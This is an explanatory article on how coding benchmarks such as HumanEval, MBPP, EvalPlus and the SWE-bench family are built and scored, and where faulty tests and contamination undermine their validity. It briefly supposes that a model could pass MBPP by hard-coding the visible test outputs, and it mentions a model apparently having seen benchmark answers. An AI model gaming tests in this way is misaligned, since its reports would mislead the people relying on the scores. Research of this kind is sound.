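# Whether SWE-bench-Style Repair Benchmarks Measure Agent Competence, and What Text-Only Programming Evaluations Leave Out

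## How coding benchmarks work and what makes a score valid

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatically graded answers. Researchers and AI companies give the tasks to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. They then run tests on the model's code and report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the code passes every required test. Companies quote pass rates when they release a new model, and many readers take them as a measure of how well the model can program. Whether a pass rate measures that depends on what the tasks required and what the tests checked.

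### One task from prompt to verdict

In task 58 of HumanEval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021, the model has to complete a function named `common`. It receives the function's first line, which gives the name and two inputs, both lists. It also receives a docstring, which is an English description inside the code. According to the docstring, the function should return the elements that the two lists share, sorted and without repeats.

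Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, printed ChatGPT's answer. The code converts both lists to sets, a Python data type that holds one copy of each element, then finds the elements they share and sorts them. This completes the task, but the last line, `return list(set(common_elems))`, converts the sorted list to a set and back to a list, presumably to make sure that no repeats remain. Python sets do not preserve order, so the last line can undo the sorting.

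The unit tests then call the function with chosen inputs and compare each result with the correct one. ChatGPT's function correctly returns [2, 3] for the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], and [] for [4, 3, 2, 8] and []. It also passes HumanEval's other tests for the task, so the model's score goes up by one task in 164. But when Liu and colleagues tried the function on [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1], it returned [8, 1, 6] instead of the correct [1, 6, 8].

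The original tests missed the mistake by luck. The standard version of Python stores a small set of whole numbers in eight slots, and each number's remainder on division by eight decides its slot. So 2, 3 and 4 go into slots two, three and four and come out in order, but 8 goes into slot zero and comes out before 1 and 6. A reader who sees only the pass rate can't detect this, because a function that happened to work on a few inputs counts the same as a correct one.

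### HumanEval and MBPP

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote HumanEval to evaluate Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot. It consists of 164 Python problems, each with a function signature, a docstring, a reference solution and several tests (7.7 on average). The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to problems from many other sources. For example, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces.

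The problems look alike but vary widely in difficulty. One is to add 1 to every number in a list, and a single answer from Codex had a 90% chance of passing. Another is to sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and the chance was 17%. A third is to write a function that unscrambles text, given the function that scrambled it by rotating its letters in groups of three. Codex managed that about once in 200 tries.

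Benchmark designers chose to run tests because comparing code as text is unreliable. Earlier researchers had mostly compared a model's code with the text of a reference solution, using measures such as BLEU, which counts overlapping stretches of words. But two programs can look quite different and do the same thing, and a program can be wrong because of a single character. Chen and colleagues checked this on their own problems and found that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. Tests check what a program does instead, but they depend entirely on which inputs the test writer thought of.

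The second benchmark, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), came from Google in the same year. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge to write a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three tests for each task. This gave 974 tasks that a beginner should be able to do. The problem statement is usually one sentence, and the median solution is five lines long. A typical task is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, as 73 is (73 = 2 × 37 − 1).

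In MBPP, the model sees the three tests along with the task description, so it could pass by writing a function that only returns the three expected results. Austin and colleagues checked for this by running solutions on held-back test cases. Most solutions passed those too, with occasional exceptions. The visible tests therefore seem to have clarified the task more than they gave away the answer, at least for the models of 2021.

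Some of the crowdworkers' tasks were ambiguous, such as "count the number of squares in a rectangle", and some had tests that did not match the description. The Google team reviewed part of the collection by hand and kept 426 tasks that were clear to a human reader. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, editing the questions raised the same model's score from 63% to 79%.

In early results, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one answer per problem, while GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none. Google's largest model solved 59.6% of the MBPP test problems, but it had 80 attempts at each, and one passing attempt was enough. The Codex and Google scores measure different things, which is why the number of attempts needs its own notation.

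### Counting repeated attempts

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one prompt may produce a correct function the first time and a broken one the second. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers to a task passes all the tests. The obvious way to estimate it is to generate k answers and see whether any of them passes, but the outcome then varies a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues generate more answers than they need and calculate

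pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each task, then average over the tasks. Here n is the number of answers generated for the task, c is the number of those that pass, and k is the number of tries allowed. C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator therefore counts all the ways to draw k answers from the n, and the numerator counts the draws that consist only of failures. Their ratio is the chance that a random draw contains no correct answer, and 1 minus that is the chance that it contains at least one.

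Suppose a model writes ten answers to a task and three of them pass, so n = 10 and c = 3. For a single try, pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For five tries, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to draw five answers, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For eight tries, pass@8 is exactly 1, because there are only seven failures to draw.

Chen and colleagues showed that estimating pass@k as 1 − (1−p)^k, where p is the measured pass@1 rate, is biased downwards. In the example, this formula gives 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83. It treats the five draws as if each answer were put back before the next draw.

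The choice of k can greatly change how capable a model appears. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that an Italian model scored 45.2% on HumanEval at pass@1 and 92.0% at pass@8. With one attempt per problem, the model fails more often than it succeeds. With eight, it produces at least one correct answer to nearly every problem, but somebody has to pick that answer out. As Chen and colleagues point out, pass@k amounts to choosing the best of k answers with the help of an oracle that already knows the tests, and a programmer who asks for a new function normally has no such oracle.

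Benchmarks can also measure how often a model solves a task on every attempt. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models five attempts at each task in a stricter version of HumanEval. GPT-5.4 solved 96.95% of the tasks at least once but only 88.41% on all five attempts. GPT-5.6-sol had a slightly lower pass@1 than GPT-5.4 but solved more tasks all five times. Which model is better depends on whether average success or reliability matters more. A pass rate reported without a qualifier nearly always means pass@1, which is the sensible default for a tool that people use once per request.

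### What happened when researchers added tests

Liu and colleagues found the faulty `common` function by searching systematically for such cases. They built EvalPlus, a set of programs that generates extra tests for an existing benchmark. For each HumanEval task, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and asked for difficult inputs, which gave them about 30 to start from. A second program then made small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until there were around a thousand new ones. They ran the function from the model being tested and the reference solution on the same inputs, and counted any disagreement as a failure. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task, up from 9.6 in HumanEval. The 9.6 figure is higher than the 7.7 that OpenAI reported, partly because four tasks have more than 100 automatic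 checks each.

Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models tested. These are four of them, all from 2023, with one answer per task:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

About one in seven of GPT-4's passes failed the new tests, and ChatGPT fell from a tie for second place in this group to last. The change in ranking seems more serious, because most people use benchmarks to compare models. If weak tests had inflated every score by the same amount, those comparisons would still have been valid.

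A lost pass may not mean the program is wrong. Liu and colleagues list several tasks on which the usual failure was a slow method for computing a number sequence, one that takes far too long on larger inputs. Whether slow code is incorrect depends on what the user needed. The choice of test inputs mattered far more than their number. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a small subset the team selected, about 16 tests per task, which was within two points of its score on the full set.

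The same exercise also showed that 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions (11%) were defective. One of them, a function that checks whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests had caught this error.

EvalPlus later did the same for MBPP, with 35 times as many tests as the original. In its leaderboard data, three models from late 2023 scored lower on the extended version: GPT-4-Turbo fell from 83.5% to 70.7%, GPT-3.5-Turbo from 82.5% to 69.7% and Gemini Pro from 72.9% to 57.9%. Broken tasks may explain part of these drops. In April 2024 the maintainers removed 21 of them from the 399 tasks in the extended MBPP and told users to expect pass rates about four points higher. A model that had scored 70.7% while failing all 21 would gain about that much. Adding tests made the benchmark stricter, mostly with good reason,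 but it also introduced or exposed some faults that counted against every model.

### Where the scores stand now

Models of 2026 have little room left to improve on HumanEval, even with the tests added in HumanEval+. On this version, Li and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 95.24% for Claude Opus 5, 94.76% for GPT-6 Astra and 93.90% for GPT-5.4. The lowest of the eight models they compared, o3-pro, reached 90.73%, which is 4.5 percentage points below the best, or about seven of the 164 tasks. The statistical uncertainty is as large as the differences between models, and the 95% intervals for the best model (92.0% to 98.2%) and the worst (86.2% to 94.8%) overlap.

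A ranking based on such numbers means little, even if the tasks are good. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) still uses both HumanEval and MBPP to study how models repair their own mistakes, but acknowledges that people consider them fairly easy by 2025 standards. Companies have also moved to other benchmarks. Neither HumanEval nor MBPP is among the nine that Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) collected from the reports on three leading models in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*.

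### Why one function in one reply tests no agent

High HumanEval scores are good evidence that current models can write a short Python function from a clear description, usually at the first attempt. Extending that conclusion to software work in general, and to agents in particular, is harder to justify.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as reading a file, running a command or clicking a button, sees the result and chooses the next action. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the instructions and the loop. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from scratch, uses a fairly simple scaffold, with one tool for viewing and editing long files and another for declaring the task finished. Even so, the model Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 98 turns per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 141.

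In HumanEval, the model answers in one turn, and everything relevant is in the prompt. There is no repository (the collection of files that makes up a software project), so the model never has to find out where a change belongs or what else might break. The original format also has no tools, so the model cannot run its function and look at the output. Because it gets no feedback after replying, a model that would have noticed and fixed its error gets the same score as one that would not. Chen and colleagues knew that real programming involves repeated attempts and bug fixes, and they offered the many samples of pass@k as an approximation. The approximation is rough because the samples are independent, so the model never learns from a previous attempt.

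An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that HumanEval+ tasks are poorly suited to measuring how well models use feedback from running code, even when the models can run it. They added a Python tool and told the models to test their solutions before answering. Five of the eight models compared above used the tool in every one of their 820 attempts, and the scores changed by between −0.98 and +1.71 points. The models already failed so few tasks that there was little room for improvement, so the result does not imply that running code is useless. Feedback could make a large difference when models were weaker. In a 2021 experiment by Austin and colleagues, four rounds of short hints from a human raised the share of problems solved from 30% to 65%. The original HumanEval score reflects only whether a model gets a solution right the first time, which is a different ability from correcting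 it after a hint.

Li and colleagues also ran the same eight models on their own benchmark of business tasks, such as handling a refund or an insurance claim. The agent has to question a customer, follow company rules and update records. Scores ranged from 19.31% to 66.50%. o3-pro trails GPT-5.4 by about 3 points on HumanEval+ but by 46 on the business tasks. Because the business tasks don't involve programming, this gap can't show how well either model would do as a software agent, but it makes it hard to believe that a HumanEval score measures general competence at completing tasks with tools.

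An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) reports results for 36 model-scaffold combinations on software engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the largest share of tasks in both Claude Code (37.8%) and OpenCode (29.7%), but in Cline, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for the lead at 31.2%. Anyone who reports that one model is a better agent than another should therefore name the scaffold.

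### Construct validity

Psychologists have long dealt with this kind of problem, and benchmark researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. A construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, the way one measures height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs in this sense. "Programming ability" and "agent competence" are both constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it instead as the degree to which the score is evidence for claims about that ability.

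The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. Whether HumanEval is valid therefore depends on what its scores are taken to mean. A score of 95% is decent evidence that a model writes short Python functions well, but almost no evidence that it could take over a programmer's work.

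Messick names two main threats to validity. The first is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in score caused by something other than the ability being tested. It can lower or raise scores. Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5-Turbo failed two HumanEval+ tasks because it called a reporting tool in the scaffold instead of submitting its code, which lowered its score for reasons unrelated to its ability to write the functions. The ambiguous MBPP descriptions also lowered scores, since a model that guessed the wrong meaning lost the point however well it could program. As an example of a raised score, Messick gives a reading test whose passage some pupils already know well. The equivalent in coding is a model whose training data included the task and its solution. Weak tests also inflate scores, as they did for ChatGPT on the `common` function.

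The other threat is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Austin and colleagues tagged a random sample of 100 MBPP tasks and found that 58% were mathematical and 43% involved processing lists (a task could have several tags), while only 2% centred on other data structures. A model could do very badly on that last group and lose few points. The omissions are much larger when compared with the whole of a programmer's work. Neither HumanEval nor MBPP contains a task that requires reading someone else's program and finding the fault in it. SWE-bench partly fills this gap with tasks drawn from real bug reports.

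EvalPlus made the verdict on each function more trustworthy by adding tests to each task, which removed one source of irrelevant variance. But it left the tasks themselves unchanged, and a benchmark with flawless tests can still sample only a small part of the ability its users want to measure.

Such checks are not routine. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, 5.7% of which covered code generation. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators said it did, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten relied on complete real-world tasks. These figures cover the whole field up to 2024, so they don't establish how valid coding benchmarks in particular are, and running the code at least gives those benchmarks a firm basis for scoring.

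Coding benchmarks commonly omit block-based programming, in which people build programs by dragging graphical blocks together on a screen, as children do in Scratch. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) observe in *See, Plan, Snap* that HumanEval, MBPP and SWE-bench are all confined to text-based programming, which means writing programs as lines of characters, as in Python or Java.

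## How SWE-bench turns a repaired bug into a score

SWE-bench measures whether a language model can repair an existing program. Each task comes from an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The model gets a user's complaint and the project's files from before anyone addressed it, and must return a patch, which is a set of changes to those files. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) drew the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* from 12 Python projects. They searched the projects' histories for repairs that already came with tests, rather than having people write new problems, as was done for HumanEval and MBPP.

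### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

A GitHub user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a public post that describes it. A developer with a solution sends a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Careful developers include tests with the repair, so a merged pull request can supply both an answer and the tests for grading other answers.

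Jimenez and colleagues narrowed the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023 to 12 projects, including Django (for building websites), SymPy (for algebra) and Matplotlib (for drawing charts). They preferred popular projects because these tend to have better tests and clearer rules for contributors. Together the 12 projects had 93,139 pull requests.

A script kept pull requests that the maintainers had merged, that were linked to an issue in their text or commit messages (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and that changed at least one test file. This left 11,407 candidates. The script then separated each candidate's changes to test files, which became the hidden tests, from its other changes, which became the reference fix, also called the gold patch.

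Next, the team had to get the old code running. A version of Django from several years ago may need old versions of Python and other packages, and with newer ones it can fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. The team therefore built an environment by hand for each release of each project, with suitable versions installed. They also made their own copies of the repositories so that later changes to the originals couldn't break a task.

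In these frozen environments, the team ran the hidden tests on the old code, applied the reference fix and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate only if everything installed and ran, and at least one test changed from fail to pass. They also dropped tasks whose first run produced errors typical of missing names. Such errors suggest that the tests call a function the developer created as part of the fix, whose name nobody could guess from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in 40 of the original pull requests.

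The remaining tasks are unevenly spread across repositories. Django supplied 850 and SymPy 386, together more than half the benchmark, while the web framework Flask supplied 11. A model that handles Django code well would have a considerable advantage.

### One task from complaint to verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a simple example, a SymPy issue titled "kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment". A user gave the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` to the function `kernS`, which should have turned it into an algebraic expression. Instead, Python raised an error at the line `hit = kern in s` because the variable `kern` had no value yet. The issue contains little else. The average SWE-bench issue is 195 words long, and the average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests.

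The agent receives the issue and a copy of the old SymPy code, but not the hidden tests. The user's example includes the line `from sympy.core.sympify import kernS`, which shows which file contains the function. The agent can read the function there and run the example to reproduce the error. The error message implies that the function sometimes reaches the `hit` line without having created `kern`, so the agent needs to find out when that happens. It could then edit the code so that `kern` always has a value, or so that Python skips the line when it doesn't. After running the example again, and perhaps some of SymPy's existing tests, the agent stops, and its edits become the patch.

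The grading program takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The developer who originally fixed the bug had added this line to a test:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

Tests that fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix are fail-to-pass tests. Tests that pass both before and after the fix are pass-to-pass tests. Tests that fail even with the fix don't count. The agent solves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A missing test result counts as a failure, and so does a patch that the evaluation program can't apply.

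### What each set of tests can detect

Fail-to-pass tests show whether the reported fault is gone in the cases the developer thought to test. The median task has one such test, and only 40% of tasks have two or more. In the SymPy example, a patch that treated the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` as a special case would pass the new test, even if other formulas still caused the same error. An agent could write such a patch without seeing the test, because the issue contains the same formula.

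Pass-to-pass tests check whether a patch has broken features that worked before. The median task has 51, but they come only from the test files that the original pull request changed. If a patch to SymPy's parsing code broke its calculus functions, and the tests for those functions were in a file the pull request hadn't changed, the grader would miss the damage. OpenAI describes these tests as a check that unrelated parts of the program still work, but they check only the parts those files cover.

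Within these limits, tests can catch fairly subtle mistakes. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, in which one kind of section was badly formatted when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model the team had trained for such repairs, found the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A test with the setting off exposed the error. The patch might have satisfied the user who had complained, but it would have introduced a new bug for anyone who kept the setting off.

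The all-or-nothing rule gives no credit for a partial repair. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores zero, the same as a patch that does nothing. This is harsh but defensible, since maintainers don't want a repair that breaks something else. In 2023 the rule made little difference to the scores. Most of the unsuccessful patches that the grader could apply made no fail-to-pass test pass, and 60% to 70% of those had no effect on any test. Partial credit would also be hard to award when a task has only one fail-to-pass test, because that test either passes or fails.

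### Why the design caught on

When SWE-bench was released, GPT-4 was already solving most of HumanEval, but the best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the new benchmark's tasks.

That figure is for a model that wrote its patch in a single reply, not for an agent. A search program chose files whose words matched the issue and put them in the prompt. At one of the prompt lengths tested, the search found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2 solved 4.8% of the tasks when the prompt contained exactly the right files. The low starting score was therefore partly due to the method, and agents that could search for themselves had a lot of room to improve on it.

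The tasks were also convincing because real users had reported the problems and real maintainers had accepted the solutions. This made a high score harder to dismiss as skill at puzzles. Tests grade the patches, so no expert has to read thousands of them, and anyone with enough computing power can run the benchmark and compare the result with a published one. The same method works for any project with issues and tests, which made the benchmark easy to extend.

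Automatic grading still depends on getting old software to run on new machines. In June 2024 the SWE-bench team moved the environments into Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs. The research organisation Epoch AI still runs only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure of progress in AI coding. OpenAI and Anthropic have included their scores on it among the headline numbers in their release notes. Once competitors report a score, a company with a new model has good reason to report one too.

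### What the later versions changed

**Lite** came out in March 2024 to make testing cheaper. It has 300 tasks from 11 of the 12 projects. According to the SWE-bench website, the team removed tasks with images or outside links, tasks with descriptions under 40 words, and tasks whose tests check the wording of error messages. They also removed any task whose reference fix changed more than one file or more than three separate places, or created or deleted a file.

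These rules favour small repairs, although the website describes Lite as preserving the difficulty range of the full benchmark. All six models that the SWE-bench team ran on both versions did better on Lite. Claude 2, for example, scored 1.97% on the full benchmark and 3.00% on Lite.

**Verified** filters out tasks that were unclear or unfairly graded. OpenAI, working with the SWE-bench team, hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. For each task, three of them independently judged whether the issue gave enough information and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more from any one of them removed the task.

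The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine learning package, a user reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The test required a warning with specific wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent never saw. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample for these and other faults, then kept 500 tasks, including as many of the longer ones as possible. OpenAI admits that the filter probably removed some good tasks too.

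Verified is cleaner than the full benchmark but also somewhat easier. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Easier tasks explain only part of the difference, because scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks.

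**Multilingual** applies the same method to languages other than Python, with 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages, including Java, Rust and C. Its creator checked each task by hand and rejected those with vague issues or tests that would exclude valid solutions. According to the SWE-bench team's announcement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of these tasks, compared with 63% of Verified. The model's success rate ranged from 58% in Rust to 29% in C and C++. The gap may reflect weaker knowledge of some languages, but nobody had rated the tasks for difficulty, and each language group has only about 43. Some projects have very few pass-to-pass tests. At least half the tasks from the web server Caddy have none, so the grader checks only that the new behaviour works in those tasks.

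There is also a version called Multimodal, in which the issues contain images.

**Pro**, from the data company Scale AI, changed the most. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) wanted larger tasks that models were less likely to have seen in training. They point out that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines, and Pro leaves out such small edits. Its reference fixes average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines and 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. No repository supplies more than 100 tasks, which prevents a single project from dominating as Django did.

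Pro's 1,865 tasks form three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Scale AI keeps them private for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Scale AI publishes results but not the code, which belongs to startups |

The public and held-out repositories have copyleft licences, which generally require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the code. The held-out set would help reveal a model that had become especially good at the public repositories, but the scores that companies quote usually refer to the 731 public tasks. These cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

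SWE-bench Pro also changed the task description given to the agent. Its designers looked for pairs of consecutive commits (saved states of a project) in which the newer one resolves a problem, then wrote a description from the surrounding discussion. OpenAI had thrown out unclear tasks, but Scale AI's staff added the missing information. They listed requirements based on the hidden tests and, where necessary, the names of functions or classes that the tests expect. Fewer correct solutions should then fail over details the description left out. But the agent now works from something close to a specification, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their results measure how well models carry out a detailed request rather than resolve an ambiguous one.

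Scale AI has corrected Pro since its release, and in February 2026 it removed some outdated unit tests from the existing dataset. Pro scores from different months may therefore be based on slightly different tests. It is unclear whether a separate "Pro V2" exists.

### The scores from 2023 to 2026

The table below lists each version's main results in order. The later figures for Verified come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and the first and last figures for Pro come from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

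| Version | Date | System | Tasks solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | October 2023 | Claude 2, without an agent | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| Original | March 2024 | SWE-agent | 12.47% | SWE-bench |
| Original | August 2024 | Best on the leaderboard | 20% | OpenAI |
| Lite | August 2024 | Best on the leaderboard | 43% | OpenAI |
| Verified | August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
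| Verified | July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | 65% | SWE-bench |
| Verified | About August 2025 | Best reported | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| Verified | February 2026 | Best reported | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| Pro, public set | September 2025 | Best at launch | 23.3% | OpenAI |
| Pro, public set | About October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% | Deng and colleagues |
| Pro, public set | About May 2026 | Best reported | 80.3% | OpenAI |

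Only scores on the same version are comparable, since GPT-4o's score doubled from the original benchmark to Verified without any change to the model. Even on Lite alone, GPT-4's scores ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

OpenAI presents the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on Pro as eight months of improvement in models, but the test conditions also changed. In October 2025 Scale AI published new results without its earlier cap on each run. In the updated paper, Claude Sonnet 4 solves 42.7% of the public tasks and GPT-5 solves 41.8%. Both models are older than the benchmark, yet these scores are far above the best result at launch. Much of the initial rise to about 42% therefore seems to have come from looser limits. The later rise to 80.3% is better evidence that the systems improved.

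Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed to a gain of six points in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores that month, citing faulty tests and signs that models had been trained on the answers, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after estimating from an audit that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

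## Faulty tests and incomplete task descriptions

A benchmark's hidden tests can reject a patch that solves the problem, which lowers the agent's score, or accept one that doesn't, which raises it. SWE-bench is prone to both errors because a developer wrote each task's tests to check one particular fix. The tests can require a function name that the developer happened to choose, and they miss cases that the developer didn't think of.

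### Correct patches that fail

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or a human.

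In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. OpenAI calls these narrow tests. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI calls these wide tests. A further 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 can reject a correct solution. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, comes with pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that say what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name, though the issue never mentions it. If an agent solves the problem in another way, Python stops at the import line and runs none of the tests in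 that file, so the agent fails the task even if its diagrams are correct. The task still passed both SWE-bench's filter for missing names and a check by three reviewers for Verified.

The task sympy-18199 has wide tests, which check behavior the task description doesn't mention. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. From the issue, the agent learns only that the function misses a root when a is a multiple of p. For example, if a is 17 × 17 and p is 17, x = 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. The developer's pull request fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, and its description also lists support for composite moduli, meaning values of p that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests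 for the other two.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a strong model often failed them, and tasks with unfair tests are more likely to be in such a group. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is the better figure for the whole benchmark. It would be too low if some of the other 362 tasks also have unfair tests, which is possible because a model can pass an unfair test by guessing the expected name or remembering it from training. The audit was also unlikely to find many tests that are too lenient, because tasks with lenient tests are easy to pass and would rarely have been among the 138.

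If no model could solve the 82 tasks, the highest possible score on Verified would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best reported score at the time. But this limit isn't firm, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the answers.

Eight months earlier, Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had put the share of faulty tasks much lower, at 5% to 10%. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is faulty. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five solved, the figure rises to 10%.

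If 35% of difficult tasks are faulty, it takes about 143 difficult tasks for the faulty ones to make up 10% of the benchmark, and OpenAI audited almost exactly that number. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how many of the difficult tasks the reviewers called faulty. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 35% and 59%, because a sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points. Brand and Denain weren't lenient either. They wanted an upper bound, and rejected one task because the issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. OpenAI's larger team may have found faults that they missed, or it may have called tasks faulty for smaller problems. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

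### Wrong patches that pass

The reviewers who selected Verified's 500 tasks looked for tests that reject valid solutions but not for tests that accept invalid ones, so it isn't surprising that later researchers found weak tests in those tasks.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended SWE-bench's tests, roughly as EvalPlus had extended HumanEval's. The researchers collected patches that had passed the official tests and used GPT-4o to write more tests for the same tasks. The model chose the files where new tests belonged, then the functions and lines, and then wrote them. If the reference fix and an agent's patch gave different results on the new tests, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

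One example comes from Seaborn, a package for drawing statistical charts. A user wanted a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a fix that removes the missing values from each input separately and raises an error if the resulting lists have different lengths. The fix passes the original test, which has missing values in both inputs. But when only x has a missing value, the lists differ in length and the function raises an error, even though the user had asked for this case to work.

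Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, 26 of them in Verified and 23 in Lite (some are in both). They also found mistakes in the SWE-bench program that reads each test's name and outcome from the printed log. In some Django logs, the name is on one line and the outcome is on the next, beside a short description, so the program recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting such errors changed the recorded test lists for more than half the tasks in each version, but exposed only 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite.

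Together, the new tests and the corrected log reader overturned 345 passes, 169 of them in Verified. Those 169 were spread over 45 systems, so the average system lost fewer than four tasks, or about 0.75 points, but this was enough to change the rank of eleven systems. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%, and after the correction both had 53.6%. The real number of wrong passes is probably higher, since the method can only expose a wrong patch if GPT-4o writes a test that the patch fails.

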